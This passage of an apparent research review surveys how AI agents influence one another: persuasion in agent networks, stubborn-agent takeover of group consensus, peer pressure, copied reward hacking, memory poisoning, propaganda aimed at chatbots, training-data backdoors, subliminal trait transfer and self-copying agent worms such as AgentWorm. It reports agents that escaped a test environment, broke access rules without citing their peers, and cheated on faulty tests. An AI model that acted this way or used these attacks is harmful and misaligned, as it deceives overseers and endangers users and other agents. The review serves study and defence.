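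In a smaller test, the researchers reversed four of the statements but kept the networks and the persuaders' places in them the same. The average movement changed direction in three of the four combinations of model and setting. The exception was GPT-4o with a single persuader, where the model's default stance was strong enough to decide the direction. So the agents were mostly responding to the content of the posts, not just to the persuader's place in the network.

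#### Agents that pass the message on

A persuader's position can reach an agent directly or through another agent that reposts, quotes or rephrases it. For every agent and round, the researchers counted both kinds of exposure and estimated how each related to the next change in the agent's score.

With two persuaders, the direct effect of each post was small but consistent. On a scale from 0 to 1, each additional post from the supporting persuader was associated with a rise of 0.0025 to 0.0055, and each additional post from the opponent with a fall of 0.0037 to 0.0069. Agents saw roughly 50 posts from each side over ten rounds. *Belief Cascades* estimates the combined effect as a rise of 0.16 to 0.26 from the supporter's posts and a fall of 0.22 to 0.32 from the opponent's, both a large part of the scale.

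Relayed posts usually had much less influence than direct ones. Relayed posts from the opposing side added up to a fall of 0.015 to 0.053 over a run. But on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a relayed post from the opponent had about as much effect as a direct one. The agents that relayed these posts had no goal of persuading anybody, so a platform that monitored only the original source would miss part of its influence.

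These estimates describe associations, because the researchers did not assign posts to agents at random. An agent that is already changing its position may like or follow different accounts and so see different posts. The direct effects remained when the researchers controlled for the agent, round, network, topic and previous score, but the relay effect lost statistical significance under some of these controls.

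The runs with one persuader are harder to interpret. Most agents in the sparser networks moved towards the persuader, but those that saw more of its posts did not consistently move further. A few posts may have been enough, or the agents may have responded to the general tone of the feed. Their instructions may also have helped, because no agent in this setting disagreed with the statement at the start.

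#### What agents write and what the probe finds

The agents' posts gave little sign that their positions had changed. By the second or third round, 94% of their messages used a type of appeal that a persuader had already used, such as authority or social proof. But only 0.18% announced a reversal of the agent's view and 0.11% a hardening, while 12.4% showed some softening. A moderator who read the whole discussion would have seen no clear sign of which agents the persuader had won over.

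The persuaders' plans also did not reliably predict what they posted. Each persuader wrote down its strategy before posting, but only 72.7% of the planned appeals appeared in the finished text. The gap was widest for social proof, which appeared in 84.8% of plans but 49.6% of messages. A separate model labelled the appeals, and human judges considered 87.3% of its labels correct.

The four models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all at least a generation behind the leading models of late 2026, so the sizes of these effects may not apply to newer models. Researchers would still have to check any model for a gap between what an agent writes and what a probe measures, because that gap is a problem of method.

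### How one stubborn agent can move a group

If agents revise their positions in response to one another, an agent that never revises its own has an advantage. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) worked out how large this advantage is. Their attacker takes part in the discussion like any other agent but keeps insisting on one answer. It cannot inject commands or change another agent's instructions. In idw's press release about the work, *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), Abedini gives the example of an open network where agents from several providers work together and one provider sets up its agent to steer the group's decision.

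The researchers used the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists developed to describe how people's opinions change in a group. In each round, agent i updates its position b_i as follows:

b_i(t+1) = γ_i s_i + (1 − γ_i) [α_i b_i(t) + (1 − α_i) Σ_j w_ij b_j(t)]

The agent's new position is a weighted average of three terms. The first is s_i, the position the agent held before the discussion, which may come from its training or instructions. The weight on s_i, γ_i, is called stubbornness. The remaining weight is divided between the agent's current position, with weight α_i, and the positions of its neighbours. The weights w_ij show how much attention the agent pays to each neighbour and add up to 1.

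If an agent starts at 0.2, with γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, and its neighbours all stay at 1, it moves to 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.52 after one round. Over further rounds it approaches 0.73 rather than 1, because every update gives some weight to its original position.

If γ is zero for every agent, nothing pulls them back. Abedini and colleagues show that a single agent that never changes its position will then bring every agent connected to it, even indirectly, to its view. It does not need a good reputation or better reasoning. If the others pay it little attention, they still adopt its view, but more slowly.

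When the other agents have some stubbornness, the outcome depends on the attacker's place in the network. The researchers count a takeover when the attacker's initial position has more than half the weight in the group's average final position. They summarise the other agents' openness to their peers in a single number:

ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − (1 − γ)α)

For the agent in the example, ψ is 2/3. The table gives the conditions for a takeover in a group of N agents, where w is the share of attention that the attacker receives from the agents that hear it. In a star-shaped network, one central agent communicates with all the others, and they communicate only with it.

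| Attacker's position | Condition for a takeover | With N = 10 and ψ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star | ψ > (N − 2) / (2(N − 1)) | ψ must exceed 0.44, so the attacker wins |
| Any place in a fully connected group | w > ((N − 2) / N) × ((1 − ψ) / ψ) | w must exceed 0.40 |
| Edge of a star | w > (N − 2)(1 − ψ²) / (2ψ + ψ²(N − 2)) | w must exceed 0.91 |

In a fully connected group of ten where each agent gives equal weight to all the others, the attacker has 1/9, or 0.11, of each agent's attention. It would need almost four times that share to take over. As such a group grows very large, the influence of one ordinary member falls towards zero. The agent at the centre of a star network keeps its influence however large the network is, because the other agents receive messages only from it.

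An ordinary account on a forum with many thousands of agents is therefore poorly placed to sway the others unless it attracts far more than its share of attention. It could do so with a post that reaches the top of the feed, or with fake accounts that pretend to agree with it. The platform itself, or an agent that summarises discussions for others, is closer to the centre of a star network.

Abedini and colleagues also tested the formula on groups of language models and found that it closely described their discussions across several model families and tasks. Positions usually settled in fewer than ten rounds. But the agents in such a group are trying to agree on an answer. The formula also assumes that hearing a position either draws an agent towards it or has no effect, so it cannot represent an agent that reacts against pressure, as one did in an experiment where its colleagues pressed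 it to break a rule.

### Following what others do

The security company Check Point ran this experiment after an incident in July 2026. Agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents had left notes for one another in a shared software cache. In one note, an agent acknowledged that the exploit was outside its task but gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as reasons to continue.

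In Check Point's experiment, described in *Peer pressure works on AI agents* (Laurmaa, 2026), an agent on a finance team had to complete a report, but its instructions forbade it to open the folder containing the file it needed. The right response was to report the problem and ask for help. Before each step, the agent read a message board with updates from ten teammates, all scripted by the researchers. The researchers adjusted the scenario so that the agent would open the folder in about half of the runs, which left room for the rate to rise or fall. The actual starting rate was 33% in one series of tests and 44% in another.

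The agent broke the rule less often when its teammates argued for doing so. The violation rate fell from 33% to 11% when the teammates insisted that someone had lifted the restriction and that several of them had already read the file. It was 9% when they argued that a quick look would do less harm than three blocked tickets, and 17% when a teammate who had helped the agent earlier asked for a favour in return. The agent answered one of these arguments by calling the rule "categorical".

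In the other series, the teammates first agreed with the rule and promised to follow it. Later, some of them reported that they had reconsidered and opened the file. They gave no reasons and did not ask the agent to do the same. The agent broke the rule in 44% of runs with no reversals and in 98% of runs with eight. In an earlier version of the test, a single reversal raised the rate from 33% to 48%.

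The insistent teammates had also claimed to have read the file, so learning that others had opened the folder cannot by itself explain the difference. But those teammates pressured the agent to break a rule, which is a familiar sign of an attack and something developers train models to resist. A colleague who quietly changes course makes no request for the agent to refuse. The earlier promise may have helped too, by making these colleagues look like careful rule-followers who had found a good reason for an exception.

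The agent committed more than 400 violations and never mentioned its teammates as a reason. An owner who read its explanations would therefore not have learned what had influenced it. Check Point sells security products and did not name the model it tested. It tested only one model, in one scenario adjusted to leave the agent undecided, so the results cannot show how often peers would influence agents in ordinary work.

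#### Copying a colleague's cheat

Larger experiments support the finding that example matters, and help explain why. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty and would reject correct code. An agent could submit the correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code that produced the output the faulty test expected.

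Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7% of its agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated as well, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. One accepted cheat also raised the rate from 9% to 86% on GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% on GPT-5.6 Terra.

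A cheat in the record could show other agents both that the system tolerates cheating and how to do it. Vaid found evidence for both effects by keeping the code the same and changing the label. When a note added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so approval mattered, but most agents copied the cheat without it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

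Permission could also lead agents to cheat without any example to follow. Vaid traced much of the cheating in new teams to one sentence in their instructions, which said that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents that worked alone with this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members that had an empty record and no such sentence.

Recommending the cheat had no more effect than the example alone. When the cheater also recommended its method in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the recommendation. A warning from an honest agent, which named the faulty test and the rule, reduced the number to 18. Argument can thus work well when it supports the instructions an agent already has. But the warning did not stop most agents once the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% of them still cheated.

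Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so not every current model is swayed by example. However, one developer's models are not always safer than another's. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

#### When a peer only describes what it did

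*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) found much smaller effects. The study put 1,260 agents into teams of three and gave each a programming task with one test that contradicted the specification. The agents ran on seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A scripted fourth teammate then either posted that it had cheated and that everyone cheated on such tests, posted that it had left the test failing and had explained the problem, or posted nothing.

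With a silent teammate, 62.9% of agents cheated. The rate rose to 66.2% when the teammate confessed to cheating and fell to 55.7% when it gave an honest report. The effects were larger in some models than these averages suggest, because peers influenced only the models that cheated only some of the time. In the researchers' earlier work, two of the seven models had never cheated and one always had.

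Two differences from Vaid's experiments probably explain most of the gap. Ozer and colleagues' agents each had their own task, so a teammate's confession described the trick but gave the agent no working code to copy. All the agents were also told in their instructions that the system would accept the task when every test passed. A similar sentence was enough to produce cheating in Vaid's experiment, which may be why so many agents here cheated without encouragement from a peer.

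The confession also affected how agents justified themselves. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% of those that had read the confession described cheating as normal, compared with 3.4% of those whose teammate was silent. Check Point's agent had never mentioned its peers. An agent's explanation can therefore sometimes reveal a peer's influence, but peers may also influence an agent that never mentions them.

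#### Agreement with the majority

Peers can affect a model's answers as well as its conduct. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reported on models that did well on a simple visual test when alone but gave wrong answers under group pressure. This tendency to conform lets large numbers of agents coordinate without a leader, but can also lead them to adopt unsafe values. A developer could not remove it entirely without making agents worse at working together.

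### Live agents

Experiments with scripted colleagues and simulated networks can isolate a cause, but they do not show whether agents influence each other in the same way in unplanned exchanges. *Agents of Chaos*, a study from February 2026, describes agents that ran in a live laboratory environment with email, chat and lasting memory while researchers tried to mislead them. In some cases, unsafe behaviour passed from one agent to another. In another case, one agent warned a second about suspicious requests, and both became more cautious. These are individual cases, so they cannot show which outcome is more common.

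## Can AI-written text leave a lasting mark on other models?

AI-written text can leave a lasting mark on other models through an agent's memory, search results or training data, though the evidence is stronger for some channels than others. A false memory lasts until someone deletes it or other memories crowd it out. A web page can affect models for as long as search engines list it, and a trait learned in training can last for the life of the model. Researchers have planted false memories in commercial assistants, and auditors have found public chatbots repeating propaganda from the web. Most of the evidence on training comes from laboratories.

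### Memories that outlast the conversation

Many assistants save facts about their users and add them to the context of later conversations. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an outsider could plant a false one. The attacker controlled only a document that the user asked the assistant to read. For the attack to succeed, the document had to make the assistant save a false memory, for example that the user wants every exported file uploaded to a certain address. The assistant then had to retrieve that memory in a later conversation and act on it. By then the document was no longer in the context, and the memory looked like something the user had said.

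One model drafted the attack text, and a second explained why unsuccessful drafts had failed. This produced a template that could carry any false memory. The researchers tried it on six models with 700 combinations of document and memory. When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories about things like the user's preferences and beliefs, and 91.5% of those meant to change an agent's actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% and 6.5%. GPT-5.5 saved less than 5% when the document contained only a fake user review, so the wording made a large difference.

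A saved false memory rarely mattered unless the later request was related to it. A separate model chose which memories to add to each new conversation, and it picked the false one at least 90% of the time for related requests and at most 18% of the time for unrelated ones. Once the false memory was in the context, agents did what the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of related tasks. Over the whole process of saving the memory, selecting it and acting on it, the attacks on agents succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tasks.

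Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three assistants' public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved 24 of the false memories, and Kimi saved 22, so the weakness existed in real products. But the researchers chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so these figures do not measure how often a new attack would succeed. They also tested only whether the assistants saved the memories, not whether the assistants later acted on them.

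#### How the effect spreads and fades

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) write in *When Agents Remember Too Much* that an earlier attack worked only if the agent saved the same text hundreds of times, so software that removes duplicates would have stopped it. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) showed in *MemoryDojo* that one exposure can be enough. They added a malicious instruction to a single tool result, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks, each in a new session. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and used five different memory systems.

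When a model had optimised the instructions for each memory system, the attack affected at least one later task in 71% of task sequences on A-MEM, the most vulnerable system, and in 30% on Graphiti, the least vulnerable. In the session where the agent first read the instruction, it obeyed in only 19% of sequences on A-MEM and 4% on Graphiti. The later sessions gave the attack more chances to work, but the gap shows that an agent can ignore an instruction at first and obey it later. Graphiti saved the instruction every time, but was safer because the short facts it retrieves about how things are related often left the instruction out.

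The instruction could also multiply within an agent's memory, because when an agent followed it, the record of that session became a new memory containing the same instruction. Among later sessions in which the optimised instruction resurfaced, 37% to 63% included such a copy, depending on the memory system. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching memories can make an instruction look like established practice. A saved instruction can also be to pass the attack on, as with worms that persist in an agent's configuration.

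In longer sequences that mixed several kinds of work, the effect weakened over time in four of the five systems but held steady in Letta, which keeps a block of core memory in every session's context. When the agent's memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, the attack affected fewer later tasks in every system, and none in Letta. In Memora, the worst affected, it changed only 5.3% of later tasks, but 45% of sequences had at least one changed task. Tests that start with an empty memory therefore probably overstate the danger to an assistant that someone has used for months.

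Businesses already try to advertise by getting AI assistants to remember them favourably, a practice called AI Recommendation Poisoning. Clicking a button that offers to summarise a page opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in, including an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 such prompts from 31 companies in links that passed through email. Microsoft counted attempts, so the number of assistants that saved the instruction is unknown. Some of the companies' sites also had forums or comment sections, and Microsoft warns that an assistant told to trust a site may also trust what strangers post there.

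Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that saving and retrieving memories more readily makes agents better at long tasks but also easier to poison. They add that existing defences against prompt injection only partly protect against this poisoning.

### Pages written for chatbots to find

A chatbot with web access turns a user's question into search queries and adds passages from the pages it finds to its context. Someone who wants to influence the answer only needs to publish pages that the search tool will find. A single page can affect every chatbot that retrieves it, because the influence does not depend on any one user's memory.

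The best-known attempt is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. The French agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024 and counted more than 190 sites. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model for European languages, the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. It has few human readers. The Decoder reported that one site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Many researchers therefore think the network is aimed at search engines and AI models. They call this tactic "LLM grooming".

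Most of the network's articles are copies or translations from Russian state media and similar sources, so AI may not have written the original claims. Other Russian operations, such as Storm-1516, do use AI to write articles. In July 2024, the monitoring company NewsGuard found that ten chatbots repeated Storm-1516's claims about 32% of the time. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025), NewsGuard's own account of its audits, reports that AI partly powers the operation's fake local news sites. So the chatbots were repeating stories that similar models had probably helped to write.

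#### The dispute over Pravda's influence

In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories about a third of the time. One story claimed that a Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen had died in a Russian strike while training Ukrainian forces. The Danish military denied having any such instructor. Hardly anything else online mentioned that name, so a search for it led mostly to the false story.

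Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. In April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from two countries, repeating each one to allow for random variation. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% linked to a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The links appeared only in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, not in answers about widely debunked claims.

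Alyukov and colleagues attribute this pattern to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda links would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing the full list, and counting some answers as failures even though they had flagged the claim as disinformation. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data that helps AI companies block false claims. Alyukov and colleagues call their own study preliminary.

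The two audits differ more on how often chatbots repeated Pravda's claims than on how often they cited its pages. In NewsGuard's audit, 56 of 450 answers (12%) linked to a Pravda site, according to Riddle, an online journal about Russia. The later study's figure was 8%. The choice of questions and the scoring rules probably account for much of the gap in repeated claims, which was between a third and 5%.

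Data voids and deliberate manipulation are also compatible explanations. The lack of good sources explains why a chatbot retrieves the page, but someone still had to publish the false story. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda copies almost everything. This makes careful targeting unlikely, but mass copying could fill data voids without it, since a network that publishes on every topic can expect to succeed only where it has little competition.

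Neither audit can show whether Pravda articles influenced a model's training. A link to one of the network's pages is evidence that a search tool found the page, not that the model had already learned the claim.

#### Audits in 2026

Later audits cover many more cases and support the view that data voids matter. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, used software to generate 6,000 questions from Russian propaganda and news reports about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a smaller test, done with NewsGuard, on false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Miller's *AI Manipulation* describes a study by the think tank Demos that used claims from a sanctioned Russian outlet outside the Pravda network. The Global Disinformation Index, in *Russia benefitting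 from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), asked only about topics with little or no mainstream coverage.

| Audit | Subject of the questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greene and Shapiro | Russian propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine | Under 10% of answers matched propaganda, and fewer on ordinary questions |
| Miller | Claims from one sanctioned outlet | 16.6% of 3,000 answers supported the claims |
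| NPR | 15 recent false stories from three countries | Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time |
| GDI | Contested or false claims in data voids | Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated the claims in about 70% of answers |

The GDI figure includes answers that repeated a claim but warned the reader about it. For example, when asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude reported the Russian claim and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral gave different answers when asked repeatedly, and some presented the capture as fact. Overall, Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it (about 34% of all its answers), and Claude did so in 28% (about 20% of all its answers).

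Greene and Shapiro's result is the best available guide to ordinary questions about Ukraine, while GDI's is closer to a worst case. It is unclear how often real users ask questions like GDI's. An agent may ask them more often than a person, because its task can depend on a narrow detail, such as which version of a little-known library is safe. Language matters too. Sadeghi cites tests in which chatbots were especially likely to link to Pravda in languages with few reliable sources, such as Finnish and Danish.

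In NPR's test, chatbots left a false story unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries that some search engines show above their results left it unchallenged more often than either.

Excluding known propaganda sites may not keep their claims out of chatbots' answers. When NewsGuard repeated its audit in May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated the same stories from other unreliable sites. GDI had Claude search with 191 sites excluded. The sites almost vanished from its search results, but the number of answers that agreed with the false claims barely changed (10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other). The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

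### Text that enters training

Developers train models on large collections of web pages, so text on an open platform may influence a future model. The model can then reproduce what it learned without a saved memory or a search. Cleaning up the original page after training does not undo this, because the model's weights have already changed.

#### A fixed number of poisoned documents

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a model's input contains a certain trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how many planted documents it takes to create a backdoor. They trained models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each planted document began with ordinary text, continued with a short trigger phrase and ended with several hundred random tokens. A model that learned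 the pattern would write gibberish only after the trigger.

One hundred documents did not create the backdoor reliably, but 250 did at every model size. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the planted documents made up a far smaller share of its data, about 0.00016% of the tokens. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. A likely reason for the result is that the trigger appears nowhere else in the data, so adding ordinary text does not teach the model to respond to it differently.

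The experiment tested a simple behaviour in models far smaller than today's leading ones. The researchers found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned existing models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. In other tests, more training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. A real attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters and later expose the finished model to the trigger, which could be as easy as writing a post on a forum that agents read.

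The number 250 does not apply to propaganda, because an operator who wants a model to give false answers about the war in Ukraine cannot rely on a secret trigger, and the planted text has to compete with a lot of accurate reporting. It would face less competition on topics that almost nobody else has written about, so these data voids may matter in training as well as in search.

#### Traits hidden in unrelated data

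Training data can also pass on a trait without mentioning it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything other than number sequences, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

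Harmful traits passed on in the same way. The researchers trained a teacher to write insecure code, which made it misaligned, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of a set of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students trained on numbers from ordinary teachers.

The effect depends on the two models starting from the same weights. A simplified version of the researchers' proof shows why. Let θ be the shared starting weights and δ the small change that gave the teacher its trait. This change shifts the teacher's outputs by about Jδ, where J is a matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The student starts from θ and takes one small training step, of size η, towards the teacher's outputs. Its weights then change by ηJᵀJδ.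 Multiplying this change by the teacher's own change shows whether the two point in the same general direction:

δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or not at all, whatever the training data is about. If the student starts from different weights, its matrix differs and the argument no longer holds. In the experiments, traits generally did not pass between models with different bases. The student also did not acquire the trait when the researchers only put the numbers in its context, so an agent would not pick up a trait this way just by reading another agent's posts. The risk arises when a developer trains a model on text from a closely related model.

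In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that a model could write training data that makes another model misaligned.

#### Signs of influence in deployed models

In all these training experiments, the researchers added the data themselves. Evidence about models in public use is less direct. NPR describes a study in Nature in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom, and attribute it to state control of the media. So slanted text can probably influence commercial models through training if it dominates a language. But state media write mainly for people, so the study does not show that AI-written text has had this effect.

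Accurate text can also influence models. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers about false stories once they enter its training data. TildeOpen's developers instead filtered sanctioned Russian sites, including the Pravda network, out of their training data. This was a precaution, taken without evidence that the network had changed an earlier model.

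## Can an attack spread from one agent to many?

An attack can spread from one agent to many in two ways. One post can reach many readers and hijack some of them, or each hijacked agent can pass the attack on to others. Researchers have shown in tests that self-copying attacks work, including on a live platform with more than 100 agents. Researchers who looked for a highly successful outbreak on Moltbook did not find one.

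### One post, many readers

In a broadcast, an attacker publishes one text for many agents to read. If N agents read it and each has a probability p of obeying it, the expected number of victims is N × p. With 10,000 readers and a success rate of 0.1%, roughly the rate for the most resistant models on a single attempt, the attacker can expect 10 victims. The chance of getting none is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000, so a risk that looks negligible to each owner is close to certain for the platform as a whole.

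The second figure is calculated as if the agents succeed or fail independently, but many of them run on the same few models. An average rate of 0.1% could mean that every reader has a one in a thousand chance of obeying, or that ten of the 10,000 readers run an old model that always obeys. The expected number of victims is ten in both cases. If the attacker posts again, there will be about ten new victims in the first case, but the same ten agents will obey in the second.

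An attack broadcast in a post can hijack only the agents that read the post. Once the platform deletes the post, the attack can't reach new agents unless a reader has saved or repeated it.

### Attacks that copy themselves

An attack can grow exponentially if its victims pass it on. The growth depends on R, the average number of other agents that each hijacked agent hijacks. If R is 2, the ten victims of the broadcast lead to 20 more, then 40, and the tenth new generation alone has 10,240. If R is 0.5, they lead to five more, then two or three, and the attack dies out after about 20 victims in total.

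An agent worm is a message that spreads between AI agents the way a computer worm copies itself between computers. In 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built an early one, Morris II, for email assistants. As *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) explains, the assistants' software automatically indexed incoming mail and retrieved it when the assistants wrote new messages, so a malicious email could get into the mail they sent. Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection*, also from 2024, passed an instruction directly from one model to the next in a group of cooperating agents.

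*Agent Smith* (2024), by Gu, Zheng and colleagues, used an image instead of text. It simulated up to a million agents chatting in random pairs, and one malicious image in one agent's memory was enough to start an outbreak. Its infection model compares the rate at which agents pass the image on with the rate at which they recover, an approach that later work on worms also uses.

An attack can copy itself easily when the software stores incoming material word for word. Copying is harder when a model rewrites the message at each step, because summarising or paraphrasing the attack can alter it. To address this, Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, used one model to write attacks, a second to imitate how agents summarise messages, and a third to judge whether the attack survived. Their worm crossed three hops between agents built on different frameworks. They withheld most details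 while the developers worked on fixes.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that agents adopt and then persuade others to adopt. In its experiments, chains of agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and lost their context after each meeting, so an idea survived only if an agent wrote it into a file. Some ideas kept spreading while their content changed. One began as a claim that agents owed their autonomy to American technology and, after passing through several agents, became a remark about the Linux system they ran on. Versions with an instruction to copy the text exactly kept their content for longer. An attacker who needs a precise effect therefore has reason to demand exact copies, but a filter can then search for the fixed text.

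OpenAI found self-copying attacks in June 2026 while using GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026). In the simplest case, an email got an assistant to quote the whole message in its reply, which carried the attack to the next reader. Another attack led GPT-5.5 through a series of Slack messages until it forwarded the injection. OpenAI had given the attacking model the goal of making its target repeat the injection, so these cases show that models will copy an attack, but not that such attacks arise by chance. OpenAI has not seen self-copying attacks outside its training environments.

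### AgentWorm

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a worm on unmodified copies of OpenClaw. The attacker only needs to be able to post in a channel the victim reads, and doesn't need access to the victim's computer.

An infection has three stages. In the persistence stage, an infected agent persuades another to add new steps to AGENTS.md, a file of operating rules that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. These steps tell the agent to carry out a task at startup and to send the attack whenever it replies in a shared channel. In the execution stage, the agent carries out the task when a new session starts. In the propagation stage, the agent's next routine reply in a shared channel exposes everyone else there to the attack. If a target hesitates, the infected agent keeps arguing for up to eight turns, and it can start over twice.

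The attack could travel through a web page, a skill on OpenClaw's public marketplace, or a message containing the full text. The researchers tested each route with three malicious tasks: collecting information about the computer, wasting its resources, and fetching further orders from the attacker's server. They ran each of the nine combinations 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials. A trial counted as a success only if all three stages worked.

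| Model | Success on the first attempt | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% |

The overall success rate was 63%. Skills were the most effective route at 82%, compared with 55% for messages and 51% for web pages. The attack remained in AGENTS.md after five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this.

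The researchers also followed chains of infection for up to five hops. Chains that used skills lasted 4.8 hops on average and those that used web pages 4.1, because every agent fetched the same unaltered file. Chains that relied on messages lasted 3.0 hops, as each model reworded the attack a little and a coordinator's order turned into a peer's suggestion.

Some agents refused the malicious task but still passed the attack on, so an owner who looked only for damage would miss them. Kimi-K2.5 carried out the task in 48% of trials and spread the worm in 55%.

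An adapted version of the worm succeeded in 57% of trials on Hermes Agent, a separately developed framework, so OpenClaw is not the only vulnerable framework. But none of the five models was among the most resistant of its time. The test channels were also quiet, and Zhang, Wei and colleagues expect slower spread in real channels, where other messages compete for an agent's attention and people may notice a strange request. OpenClaw's optional sandbox, which discards changes to AGENTS.md, stopped the worm completely.

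### The arithmetic of an outbreak

Zhang, Wei and colleagues used the SIS (susceptible, infected, susceptible) model from epidemiology to estimate how far the worm could spread. In this model, an individual that recovers can be infected again.

Suppose that each infected agent contacts k others in every cycle of interaction, and that the attack succeeds on each of them with probability p. While almost every agent is still clean, an infected agent then causes β = k × p new infections per cycle. Owners clean a share γ of the infected agents in the same period. If I is the number of infected agents in a population of N, then

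I(t+1) = I(t) + β I(t) (1 − I(t)/N) − γ I(t)

The factor in brackets is the share of agents that are still clean. It shrinks as the outbreak grows, so more contacts are with agents that are already infected. At the start it is close to 1, so the number of infected agents grows only if β is greater than γ. Growth stops when the infected share reaches 1 − γ/β, because new infections then equal recoveries.

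With five contacts per cycle and a success rate of 10%, β is 0.5. If owners clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, the outbreak grows by 45% per cycle at first and levels off with 90% of agents infected. If they clean 50%, the outbreak does not grow.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues applied the model to 40,000 agents, the number of active OpenClaw copies that the project reported in April 2026. They assumed five contacts per cycle and used the success rates from their own trials, so β ranged from 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5 to 4.2 for MiniMax-M2.5. When 5% of infected agents were cleaned per cycle, 95% to 97% of the population ended up infected, and with MiniMax-M2.5, infection came close to that level in seven or eight cycles. When 50% were cleaned, 37% to 58% of the population still ended up infected. Their version of the formula converts the rates per cycle into continuous ones. This lowers the results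 only slightly with 5% cleaned, for instance from 90% to 87% in the example above, but much more with 50% cleaned, where the simpler formula would give 75% to 88%.

#### A confusing label

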